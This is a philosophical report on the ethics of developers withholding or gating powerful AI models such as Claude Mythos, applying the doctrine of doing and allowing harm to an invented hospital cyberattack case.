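# The ethics of withholding or gating access to powerful AI capabilities

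## What developers withhold and why it raises a moral question

AI developers do not always release their models to the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them with almost no human guidance. Anthropic gave access to large organizations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

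In this report, withholding means not giving people access to a capability the developer already has. Gating means giving access only to some people, for some uses, or under conditions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public and gated it for its partners, whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work. The ethical question is whether a developer that does this is merely declining to do something it was free not to do, or is restricting other people and so owes them a justification. The underlying question is whether a developer can ever owe the public, or a particular laboratory or hospital, the use of what it has built.

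### An owner or a gatekeeper

People have described the Mythos decision in two ways. In the first, Anthropic is an owner declining to share. It trained the model, nobody outside had yet come to depend on it, and an outside programmer could do everything on April 8 that she could do on April 6, so withholding it took nothing from anyone. Anthropic's account of the decision fits the idea that an owner may choose not to share. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying an article from TIME magazine, also said the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI placed on their models that spring were voluntary.

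The other description makes Anthropic a gatekeeper, someone who stands between people and something they have reason to want, and decides who gets it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the approach of both Anthropic and the US government heavy-handed and warns that limits on access concentrate control over AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, made a sharper charge in April 2026. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in fewer hands, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify it. He granted that some of the safety concerns are legitimate. His charge is somewhat weakened because OpenAI restricted two of its own models that month. It also concerns motive, which doesn't settle whether Anthropic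 is an owner or a gatekeeper, since either can act from good or bad motives.

Anthropic's decision was voluntary, which seems at first to support the owner description but can also count against it. If the model matters as much as Anthropic claims, a company that answers to no rule when it chooses who may use it looks more like an unaccountable gatekeeper. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar point in the TIME article, saying that companies do not get to decide how much toxic pollution may enter a child's drinking water because that decision belongs to government. The comparison fits withholding awkwardly, since a polluter puts something into the water and Anthropic kept something out of circulation. It fits better as a complaint about who decides, which applies to releasing a model as much as to withholding one.

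### Weights, hosted access and vetting

What a developer withholds depends partly on how it would otherwise provide the model. A model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets one program query another. As Inc. Russia explains, a company that hosts its model can monitor requests and update its protections, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the weights. In this report, a model counts as released if the general public can get it by either route.

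In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that owes much of its popularity to publishing weights, adopted a policy of evaluating the download and the hosted service separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It assigns each model to one of three tiers separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in an area. A model that matches or beats the strongest one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. DeepSeek will not publish weights for models in the highest tier, those at the global frontier, without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. Its testers must also try any candidate for open release without the hosted service's protections, since people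 who download the model could run it that way.

A developer can withhold a model's weights and still release the model commercially, as Inc. Russia notes, so the decision can affect people very differently. Most users would hardly notice, but a company that must keep confidential data on its own machines would have to look for another model.

A developer that wants to serve some people and not others can vet applicants. It checks who they are, what they want the model for and perhaps how well they guard it, then accepts or rejects them. Since October 6, 2026 Anthropic has run a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

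### Seven acts that people call withholding

"Withholding" covers at least seven different acts, and a moral argument that works for one may fail for another. The acts range roughly from withholding a capability that nobody has to removing one that people were already using.

A developer may decline to build a capability. Clear examples are hard to find because companies seldom announce what they did not make. The closest is from China, where Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities by December 2026, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, though the companies may have weakened these capabilities after training rather than left them out. Not building a capability falls outside the definition of withholding given above, which requires that the developer already have it, but it belongs on the list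 because some people want developers to do this. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays a report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies should stop training new models.

Developers can also build a model and not release it. OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in 2019 for fear of disinformation and spam, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is using an unreleased model internally.

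Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model that outsiders cannot, is different from leaving the model unused. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public learned of it. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review first, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The practice has since become more visible. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relays a November 2026 account in which a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. A company that publishes such proofs shares the model's output but keeps the model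 to itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which matters for any argument that withholding is the cautious option.

A developer may also give the model to selected outsiders. On April 16, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biotechnology and the life sciences, and reserved it, at least at first, for "qualified customers" with strict internal controls. According to Vesti.bg, a spokesperson said that trusted access lets OpenAI make more capable systems available sooner to verified users. By this account, the restriction gives some people early access and does not deny the public anything.

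Releasing a model with safeguards comes closer to full release, since the public gets the model but not everything it can do. Safeguards are filters, refusals or rerouting rules that block certain uses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Anthropic built two products on one base model in June 2026: Claude Fable 5, which went to the general public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of partners and dropped those safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity.

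Users experience a safeguard as the refusal of a particular request. According to Vesti.bg, many chatbots in April 2026 refused to tell users which mutations make the COVID virus easier to transmit. James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that he finds this frustrating but thinks it is the right decision. Refusals should be considered separately from the decision to install safeguards because each refusal affects an identifiable person, whose purpose may be entirely innocent.

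Finally, a developer may withdraw access that people already have. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive. Customers who had begun to build on the models lost access to them.

Since April, Anthropic has gone from withholding a whole model to withholding, in at least one case, what a model can do in a few dangerous fields. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organizations to its original group of roughly 50 partners. On September 1, the company made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November 25 the pair had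 become Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model, with the Mythos version open only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public version scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and the gated version scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For most work outside the restricted fields, a member of the public therefore had nearly the same tool as a vetted partner. Anthropic also has models that only employees use. Outsiders cannot list them, and Business Today says they are reportedly far more capable than anything on sale.

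### Who has to give reasons

Moral philosophers divide duties into negative and positive ones. A negative duty is a duty not to interfere with people or harm them, such as the duty not to block their road or poison their well. A positive duty is a duty to help people or provide them with something, such as the duty to pull someone out of a ditch. Most people treat negative duties as stricter. We owe them to everyone at once, while nobody can help everyone, and we usually think a person may decline to give help that would require a great sacrifice.

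The two descriptions of the Mythos decision imply different kinds of duty. If Anthropic is an owner declining to share, anyone who complains must show that it had a positive duty to help them. If Anthropic is a gatekeeper, the complaint is that it violates a negative duty not to interfere with people. The choice of description also settles, at least provisionally, who must give reasons and how strong those reasons must be. An owner can say "I would rather not" and leave the other side to explain why that is not enough, but a gatekeeper needs a justification beyond its own preference.

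Who carries the burden of proof matters a good deal when the facts are not widely known. In April 2026 Anthropic asked the public to accept that its model was dangerous without seeing most of the evidence, because the company could not responsibly publish flaws that nobody had yet repaired. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* put the unrepaired share at 99 percent and noted that Anthropic had not reported how many of the flaws anyone had validated. It found elements of a publicity stunt in the decision to restrict access, which it likened to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, but allowed that the decision might be justified. These gaps in the evidence count against Anthropic if it carries the burden, and against outsiders if they do, because outsiders cannot show that the danger is small.

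Some outsiders found enough evidence to accept Anthropic's reasons for restricting the model. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced one of the announced flaws to code about 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found the fix, dated March 25. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who had begun to receive many good AI-assisted bug reports. Willison had no access to the model himself but found that acceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could have used it. Their agreement is some evidence that the reasons were good, but it leaves open whether Anthropic owed anyone an explanation. Anthropic explained itself at length, but a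 company may do that out of courtesy or prudence.

I doubt that one answer about the burden will cover all seven acts. A developer cannot gate access to a capability that does not exist, so a complaint about not building has to rest on a positive duty. Withdrawal is the opposite case, because the developer removes something the customer already had. The acts in between are harder to judge. A company that offers a model with safeguards gives the public more than a company that shelves its model, but the person whose request it refuses may feel the restriction more keenly than someone who never knew about the shelved model.

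### An invented case

Real cases come with disputed facts, so the following case is invented. A developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, but has not released it for fear that criminals would use it to attack. A hospital runs its wards on software with a serious flaw, which the model would find if anyone pointed it at the code. The person who maintains the software for the hospital has no access to the model and does not know about the flaw. A criminal group finds the flaw without the model, breaks in and shuts the system down, and patients come to harm because staff cannot treat them properly. The developer knew that flaws of this general kind were common but had never looked at this hospital's software.

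The case is plausible. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it mentioned attacks on individual hospitals among those that can put lives at risk. It later used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By the model's estimate, 6,202 of the flaws it found were of high or critical severity. Some open-source software will have a maintainer who was never invited to use the model.

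Small changes to the story alter what the developer did but not the patients' injuries. The maintainer might have had access until last week, when the developer cut it off. The criminals might have used a stolen copy of the model, or a rival's model that is nearly as good. The developer might have known about this flaw. In the original version, the criminals plainly did wrong and the only dispute is about the developer. People who see the developer as an owner will count it among the many parties that did not save the patients, while people who see it as a gatekeeper will reply that only the developer had a model that could find the flaw and had decided not to let the maintainer use it.

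## Whether not releasing a model does harm or allows it

In the invented hospital case, people who see the developer as an owner and people who see it as a gatekeeper disagree about its relation to the patients' injuries. Moral philosophers say that an agent does harm when the harm comes from the agent, and allows harm when it fails to stop harm that comes from elsewhere. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) gives two stories about Bob, who has been bitten by a poisonous snake and will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the second, the boulder is blocking Bob's road. He pushes it down the slope, and it kills Victor.

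Most people think that Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder. This judgment fits what philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. If the doctrine is right, a developer can justify withholding a model with much weaker reasons if withholding only allows harm than if it does harm. Release raises the same question, because criminals can use a released model, and the developer may then have done harm, as Bob would by pushing the boulder.

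### Effort is a poor guide

If the difference between doing harm and allowing it depended on whether the developer did anything, companies would have a reason to shelve models that they could safely share with a few hospitals. Gating a model takes work and leaving it unused takes hardly any, so a developer that gated its model would be doing harm, while one that shelved it would merely be allowing harm.

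Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished whether someone acts from whether they do harm or allow it. She observed that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance will generally spoil it, and we would not say that he merely allowed it to go badly, even though all he did was stay away. Someone can also allow harm by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites a case of Jonathan Bennett's in which a potential benefactor calls her attorney to cancel a payment, and a starving child dies for lack of it. She let the child die, although she did so by making a phone call. Both descriptions are natural, though philosophers dispute them.

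A developer that agrees to monitor a hospital's software and then never switches the model on is like the actor, because other people had planned around its help. If it instead reads an application for access and rejects it, it is more like the benefactor, who made an effort to avoid giving.

Effort is no better a guide to whether someone has avoided doing harm. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein imagines a driver who has accidentally gone up on the sidewalk and is heading for a pedestrian. If the driver just sits there instead of turning the car, he kills the pedestrian. A developer may likewise have to spend heavily on safeguards to keep its product from injuring people. If it doesn't spend the money, this omission does not show that it merely allowed the injuries.

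### The hospital case under four accounts

In the simplest version of the case, the maintainer never had the model, the criminals did not use it, and the maintainer would have used it and repaired the flaw in time if given access. Without that last condition, the developer's decision would have made no difference.

In Foot's developed view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an agent does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by sustaining that sequence when it would otherwise have stopped. The agent allows harm by removing a barrier to the sequence (enabling it) or by forbearing to prevent it. Here the sequence begins when the criminals look for a way in. They find the flaw and shut the system down, and staff can no longer treat patients properly. The developer neither started nor sustained this sequence. It also removed no barrier, because the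 maintainer had never had the model. It forbore to prevent the harm, and so allowed it.

One might object that the developer made its decision months before the criminals did anything, when there was nothing yet to prevent. Warren Quinn raised a similar objection to Foot, using the example of a man who usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He let the neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when he left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard's survey of the debate, answers that the order of events is irrelevant, and that the sequence leading to the harm need only be "appropriately independent" of what the agent does. The criminals' attack seems to meet this condition, since they planned and carried it out without the developer's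 help. Woollard admits that nobody has said exactly what this independence is. It cannot be causal independence, because if the attack would have gone the same way whatever the developer did, the developer did not allow it.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, returned to the distinction between action and inaction, but applied it only to the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. Woollard's survey illustrates this with a mountain rescuer who is driving two injured men to hospital and passes a third man in the path of a boulder. Driving is an action, but it contributes to the third man's death only by explaining why the rescuer did not stop to help, so his most direct contribution is an inaction. A developer that withholds a model also acts when it runs a partner programme, assesses risks and turns applicants away. These actions contribute to the patients' injuries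 only by explaining why the maintainer did not have the model, so Quinn would say that the developer allowed the injuries.

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wanted a distinction with no hidden moral judgement, and proposed to draw it by counting the ways a person could have moved. Suppose a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff, and near its path lies a rock that would stop it. Almost any movement a bystander, John, could make would leave the rock where it is. If the vehicle goes over, it does so because of something John did not do, and Bennett calls his role negative. If the rock is already in the path and John kicks it away, his role is positive, because only a few of his possible movements would have dislodged it. Nearly everything the developer's employees could have done that day would have left the maintainer without access. Only a few actions, such as setting up an account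 for the maintainer, would have led to the repair, so the developer's role is negative.

Bennett points out that we do not ordinarily say someone let a thing happen if he had no idea it might. The developer knew only that such flaws were common, so it is unclear whether we would say in everyday speech that it let this attack happen. Bennett would still classify its role as negative, and only then ask whether its ignorance excuses it.

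Woollard starts from Foot's sequences and asks which facts belong in one. The fact that a boulder is rolling can be part of a sequence, while the fact that no wall stands in its way is normally a background condition. She calls facts that can be part of a sequence substantial, and her main test is whether a fact is positive (something is the case) or negative (something is not the case). An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition. The relevant fact about the developer is that it did not give the maintainer the model, which is a negative fact, so by this test the developer allowed the harm.

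This result depends on whose model it is. Woollard thinks the absence of a barrier becomes part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, so Bob does harm if he drives Victor's own car out of the boulder's path. She means "belonged" in a moral sense, not a legal one. A company's legal title to a model's weights therefore does not establish that it only allows harm. That verdict depends on the company's moral claim to the model.

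All four accounts classify the plain case as allowing harm, but they disagree when a developer has to act to withhold a model. Suppose the servers would have opened to the public automatically on Friday, but an executive ordered a halt on Thursday. The order resembles the benefactor's telephone call. Only a few of the things the executive could have done that day would have stopped the release, so on Bennett's account the developer's role is now positive. Quinn's account seems to give the same result, because the most direct contribution is now an order. Quinn said that withdrawals of aid might need special amendments, but according to Woollard's survey he never explained them. Foot and Woollard can still say that the developer allowed the harm, since it only kept its own model from becoming a barrier to someone else's attack.

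It would be strange if the morality of withholding a model depended on whether its release had been set to happen automatically, and this counts in favour of Foot's and Woollard's views. It is not a problem for Bennett's view, because he thinks the distinction he draws has no moral importance.

On a simpler test, an agent does harm rather than allows it if the victims would have been better off had the agent never existed. Shelly Kagan discussed this test and gave a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance, begs his elder brother, now king, for food, and starves when the brother refuses. The younger son would have inherited the throne if his brother had never existed, but the brother still only let him die. An AI company could easily be in the same position. It might hire engineers who would otherwise have built the same model at a firm that publishes its weights. The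 maintainer would then have been better off if the company had never existed, but the company would still only have refused help.

### When a criminal uses a released model

Now suppose the developer releases the model, the maintainer never gets round to using it, and a criminal runs it on the hospital's code.

Foot's examples of enabling include opening a door so that an animal gets out and giving someone money so that he can get back on his feet. Giving a criminal a tool for finding flaws is much like giving the man money, since the recipient does the rest himself. Release would then enable the harm, and Foot treats enabling as a way of allowing. If that is right, release and withholding both allow harm, and her distinction between doing and allowing gives no reason to prefer either.

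Foot thought that people who supply things can do harm. In her view, merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous are murderers. But their customers use the oil as expected, and no second wrongdoer comes between the sale and the deaths. A released model that disabled a hospital ward while carrying out a harmless request would be more like the oil, and a developer that knew of the defect could not shift the blame onto the user.

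Quinn's account is less comfortable for developers, because their most direct contribution to the harm is the release, which is an action. With hosted access, the developer's own computers also run the model for the criminal, and Quinn thought that an object's action could count as an agent's contribution. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save people from drowning, and see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train but choose not to because you want to arrive. Quinn holds that you kill the person, because the train's action counts as yours. If you had left it running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would not have killed anyone. Most developers would be glad if someone stopped the attack, but one that notices a suspicious account and leaves it open because the customer pays well is closer to the passenger who wants the train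 to keep going.

On Bennett's account, the developer's role is positive, because few of the things it could have done would have put the model in the criminal's hands. He doubts that an intervening person makes any moral difference, since nobody would defend the plea "I didn't kill her; I merely hired someone to kill her". But unlike a developer that sells a general tool, someone who hires a killer wants the victim dead. Bennett also describes a case closer to release, in which someone opens a gate at a railway crossing and raises your chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10 percent. If a train does hit you, that person played a positive part in your death but did not kill you. A release usually changes the odds for any one hospital by far less.

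Woollard gives the intervening criminal more weight. A chain of substantial facts runs from the release to the patients, but she observes that we typically do not say someone has done harm, or even allowed it, when the chain runs wholly through another person's independent will. She leaves open what moral importance this has. Hosein similarly claims that a state is causally involved in who gets killed within its borders, but that the intervention of other people usually limits its complicity.

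Release seems to belong somewhere between doing harm and merely allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, treat enabling harm as a separate category. They think we can expect an agent to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. They have survey evidence that ordinary people also treat removing a barrier as a separate category. Their cases are about taking protection away, so applying their ranking to someone who hands over a tool extends it. The extension is reasonable because a developer that released a model did something that helped the criminal, unlike a developer that kept its model unreleased, but did not itself attack the hospital.

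A developer's part in the harm may continue after release. The philosopher Nathan Hanna discusses a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing. Hanna thinks she must give the warning even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning instead, although normally one should save five people rather than one. If something similar holds for enabling harm, a developer that finds criminals using its hosted model has to deal with them before it offers help to other hospitals. A developer that published the weights can at least issue a warning.

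### How far the distinction favours withholding

If a developer expects the same amount of harm whether or not it releases a model, the doctrine favours withholding it. Frances Kamm illustrates this use of the doctrine with a runaway trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could divert onto another track, where it would kill five others. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could do either, but it seems clear that he must not divert the trolley. Release only enables harm, so the developer's reason to withhold the model should be weaker than the bystander's reason not to divert the trolley.

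In few real decisions are the expected benefit and harm equal. Foot describes a case where the benefit is larger. Five patients in a hospital will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. She compares this with a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs the whole supply or five who need a fifth each. Foot argues that the staff may give the drug to the five, because they are only choosing whom to aid, but may not make the gas, because they would be injuring one person to aid others.

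Releasing a model that protects many hospitals but helps criminals wreck one seems similar to making the gas. The important difference is that a criminal chooses to attack, whereas nobody chooses for the fumes to drift into a room. Foot held that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them, though she thought the second was also very strict. So even if a developer must not itself injure one hospital's patients to protect five hospitals, perhaps it may release a model that protects five and leaves one more exposed to criminals. None of these philosophers says how much aid to some would justify a given injury to others, and Foot expressly declined to say that it never could.

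The preference for withholding also applies only where release would be dangerous. A model that can do little besides read X-rays is of no use to criminals, so its developer cannot cite the difference between enabling harm and allowing it as a reason to keep the model from hospitals.

Developers sometimes say that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan plainly killed Victor, even though Victor would have died anyway. Similarly, a developer whose release enables harm still enables it, rather than doing something milder, even if a rival has a similar model. But the rival's model may reduce how much harm the release adds, depending on how close a substitute it is.

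### Bathtubs and blame

The preference for withholding rests on the doctrine, which many philosophers reject. James Rachels argued against it in 1975 with two cases, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. A similar argument can be made about two developers, one that releases a model hoping criminals will use it to ruin a particular hospital, and another that withholds a model that would have protected the hospital, hoping for the same result. The developer that withheld its model seems no better than the one that released its model.

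Kamm doubts that even Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing the man would bring the child back to life, we could kill Smith but not Jones. Kagan objects to drawing a general conclusion from this pair. He thinks Rachels assumes that each feature of an act adds its own separate amount to the act's moral standing, so that a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases can make none in any other. But features may combine in another way, and the difference between doing and allowing may matter a lot when both agents mean well. Bennett agrees with Rachels's conclusion but distrusts examples of this sort, because both agents act so wickedly that nobody could detect a small moral difference between them.

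Quinn's reply is the most useful one for judging developers. He thinks the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how much blame an agent deserves for an unjustified one. You have a right that neither the police nor other citizens enter your home without permission, and the right against the police is easier to override. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. Similarly, withholding a model may need less justification than releasing it, but a developer that withholds without even that lesser justification may be as much to blame as one that releases recklessly. A company that refused the hospital's maintainer access out of spite could not excuse itself by saying it only allowed the attack.

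Bennett himself argues that the distinction, once understood, has no moral weight. A person is no less to blame for a disaster just because most of the other things he could have done would also have led to it. Bennett thinks the doctrine appeals to people because preventing harm usually demands more of them than not causing it, and that is often a good excuse for failing to prevent it. An order to do something confines a person to a small range of behaviour, like banishment to Liechtenstein, while an order not to do something leaves almost everything open, like banishment from Liechtenstein.

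AI developers can use this excuse less often than most people, because they sell access to their models and usually give up revenue by withholding the best one. If Bennett is right, such a company can seldom say that helping the maintainer would have been too burdensome, and will have to justify its decision by the danger of release. Defenders of the doctrine can answer that Bennett's objection depends on how he distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. In Woollard's version, the distinction depends on whether one person's behaviour intrudes on another, which is not obviously trivial.

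Liu's *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* tries to explain the doctrine in terms that even consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of what they bring about, could accept. On Liu's account, a killer brings about the loss of a life and of the victim's authority over that life, and also commits the further evil of unjustly interfering with that authority. Someone who merely lets a person die does not add this interference. The explanation gives withholding only limited support, because a criminal interferes with the patients whether he used the developer's model or found the flaw himself, so the further evil occurs in both cases. Release is worse only if providing the tool makes the developer a party to the interference, and a developer that hoped no criminal would use the model is at most a distant party to it.

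### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it would, if true, leave us unable to do much. Whatever we do now may set off events that injure people in the distant future, although we cannot foresee whom, so it seems that we should be as passive as possible. A developer that accepted this reasoning would never release anything, including a spell checker.

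Charlotte Franziska Unruh replied in 2023 that the stricter standard applies only to behaviour that raises someone's ex ante risk of harm, meaning the risk before anyone knows how things will turn out. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states her condition in reverse, apparently by mistake, since the reversed version would not answer the argument.) The spelling program raises nobody's risk, so its developer may release it without a special justification.

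Unruh's condition is harder to apply to a model that finds software flaws. In an invented example, every hospital has a 4 percent chance of a shutdown in a given year. Releasing the model lowers the risk to 2 percent at hospitals whose security staff can use it, but raises the risk to 6 percent at hospitals with nobody to run it, because criminals are better equipped. With equal numbers of each, the average stays at 4 percent, but the release has raised the risk for every patient in the poorly staffed hospitals, so the stricter standard applies. If the developer first helped those hospitals until a release would leave them at 4 percent or less, nobody would be at greater risk than before, and under Unruh's condition the release would be no harder to justify than continued withholding. This reasoning is one way to defend letting maintainers of critical software use a model before the public,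 as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Whether a company may stand by

Quinn and Woollard both defend the doctrine by asking what it takes for something to belong to a person. Quinn argued that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would really belong to the community, not to him. Howard-Snyder objected that this does not explain why we should have special protection against doing harm, since special rights over the upper half of the body would be no worse founded. Woollard answers that there are two ways to impose on someone. Your behaviour intrudes on what is mine if you injure me, and your needs would intrude on it if morality required me to rescue you whenever that would be best. For my body to be mine, I need protection against both, which means that others may not harm me and that I may sometimes allow harm to them.

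Only half of this defence applies easily to companies. An intrusion on someone's body is no less serious when a company is responsible for it. But the company itself has no body, so a request to let a maintainer use a model concerns its property, computing time and perhaps reputation. Woollard does not think that even individuals are always permitted to allow harm. If someone has a heart attack in front of me, she thinks, morality may require me to drive him to the hospital even if that seriously damages my car.

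According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm draws a similar contrast for machines such as self-driving cars. A ban on harming people arguably applies to machines as it does to us if it rests on the victim's moral status, but it may not apply to something without experiences if it rests on the agent's personal point of view. Companies differ from machines because the people who run them have points of view. But an engineer's life is probably no less her own because a hospital uses the model she helped to build.

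Philosophers and legal theorists have examined the question more closely for states. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm means little for a government because it is always acting. They suppose that each execution would prevent 18 murders. A government that then chooses policies against murder that exclude the death penalty, they say, knowingly chooses actions that will lead to more deaths, and so harms the extra victims. The same argument would apply to a developer that gates its model, knowing that some hospitals will suffer attacks that a general release would have prevented.

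Hosein replies that the objection to the death penalty is that the state does something terrible to particular people, which it does not do to those it fails to protect from murderers. The objection was never to the amount of government activity involved. State agents are people acting together, and he sees no reason why acting on behalf of a government should change the moral difference between harming someone and failing to help. His reply applies equally well to companies. Gating a model takes a lot of activity, but in the plain hospital case the company does none of it to the patients.

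Hosein also thinks that a state's special responsibilities towards its citizens don't change the balance between the duty to help and the duty not to harm, because they give its agents extra reasons both to help individual citizens and not to harm them. The same should hold for an AI company that has taken on a public role, for instance by undertaking to protect critical software. It would owe the hospital more help than an ordinary firm does, but it would also need a stronger justification for a release that exposed the hospital to criminals.

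His arguments defend the ban on doing harm, but the permission to stand by needs a separate defence. Bennett allows each person to give extra weight to her own interests, to those of her family and friends, and to the long-term commitments that shape her life. An individual who declines to help can sometimes say that her life would otherwise not be her own. A company has investors and a business plan but no life of this kind, so it cannot offer a comparable defence when it turns the hospital's maintainer away merely because it would rather not share. If it refuses because it fears what criminals would do with the model, it is acting for other people's safety and does not need the permission.

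## Withdrawing access, and stopping others from providing it

In the plain hospital case, the maintainer never had the model. Now suppose she ran weekly scans with it until the developer closed her account last Friday. On Monday, criminals broke in through a flaw that her next scan would have found. The patients suffer the same injuries as in the plain case. But here the developer has removed a barrier that would have stopped the attack, and philosophers who agree about the plain case disagree about this one.

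Removing a barrier is hard to classify as doing or allowing harm because the agent acts, but the force that injures the victim comes from elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "safety net" cases, and they don't all fit easily into one category. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks a gunman merely allows his victim to die. But a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems to let the first patient die, although he has to pull out the plug.

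### The net and the telephone call

Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher, described two cases in which someone stops aid that would have saved lives. In the first, a person leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter places a self-standing net underneath and leaves to do other work. The jumper's enemy removes the net, and the jumper dies. In the second, a woman has given her accountant full power of attorney. She learns that, because of a misunderstanding, he is about to give away 10 percent of her income to save the lives of people in a remote, impoverished village, and she phones to tell him not to. The enemy seems to kill the jumper, while the woman seems only to let the villagers die.

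Under McMahan's test, withdrawing a barrier merely allows harm if and only if the agent provided the barrier and it either still needs the agent's contribution or is not yet working. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm. The woman was the source of the money and the accountant had not yet paid it out, so she allows harm. A firefighter who moves his own net from under one jumper to catch five others also merely allows the one to die, because the net, though it stands without his help, has not caught anyone yet. McMahan adds that people can act on each other's behalf or as a team, so the same holds if a second firefighter moves the net.

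A hosted model easily meets the test because the developer provided it and every scan runs on the developer's computers. Closing the maintainer's account therefore counts as allowing the harm.

Samuel Rickless counts such removals as allowing harm, whoever makes them, and thinks the enemy's malice misleads us. He argues that a passer-by who moved the net from under one jumper to save five would only be allowing the one to die, even though the net was never his. A government could use this argument to defend taking a model away from some people to protect a larger number.

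McMahan's test also has difficulty with an executioner who hangs an innocent man by opening a trap door beneath him. If the executioner owns the door, the test may imply that he merely allowed the death, because keeping the door shut made continuous use of his property. Rickless answers that the man faced no threat until the executioner created one. This answer is useful for models that do more than look for flaws. A developer that switches off a model controlling a hospital ward's ventilators, while patients depend on them, could hardly claim that it merely allowed their deaths because it owned the model.

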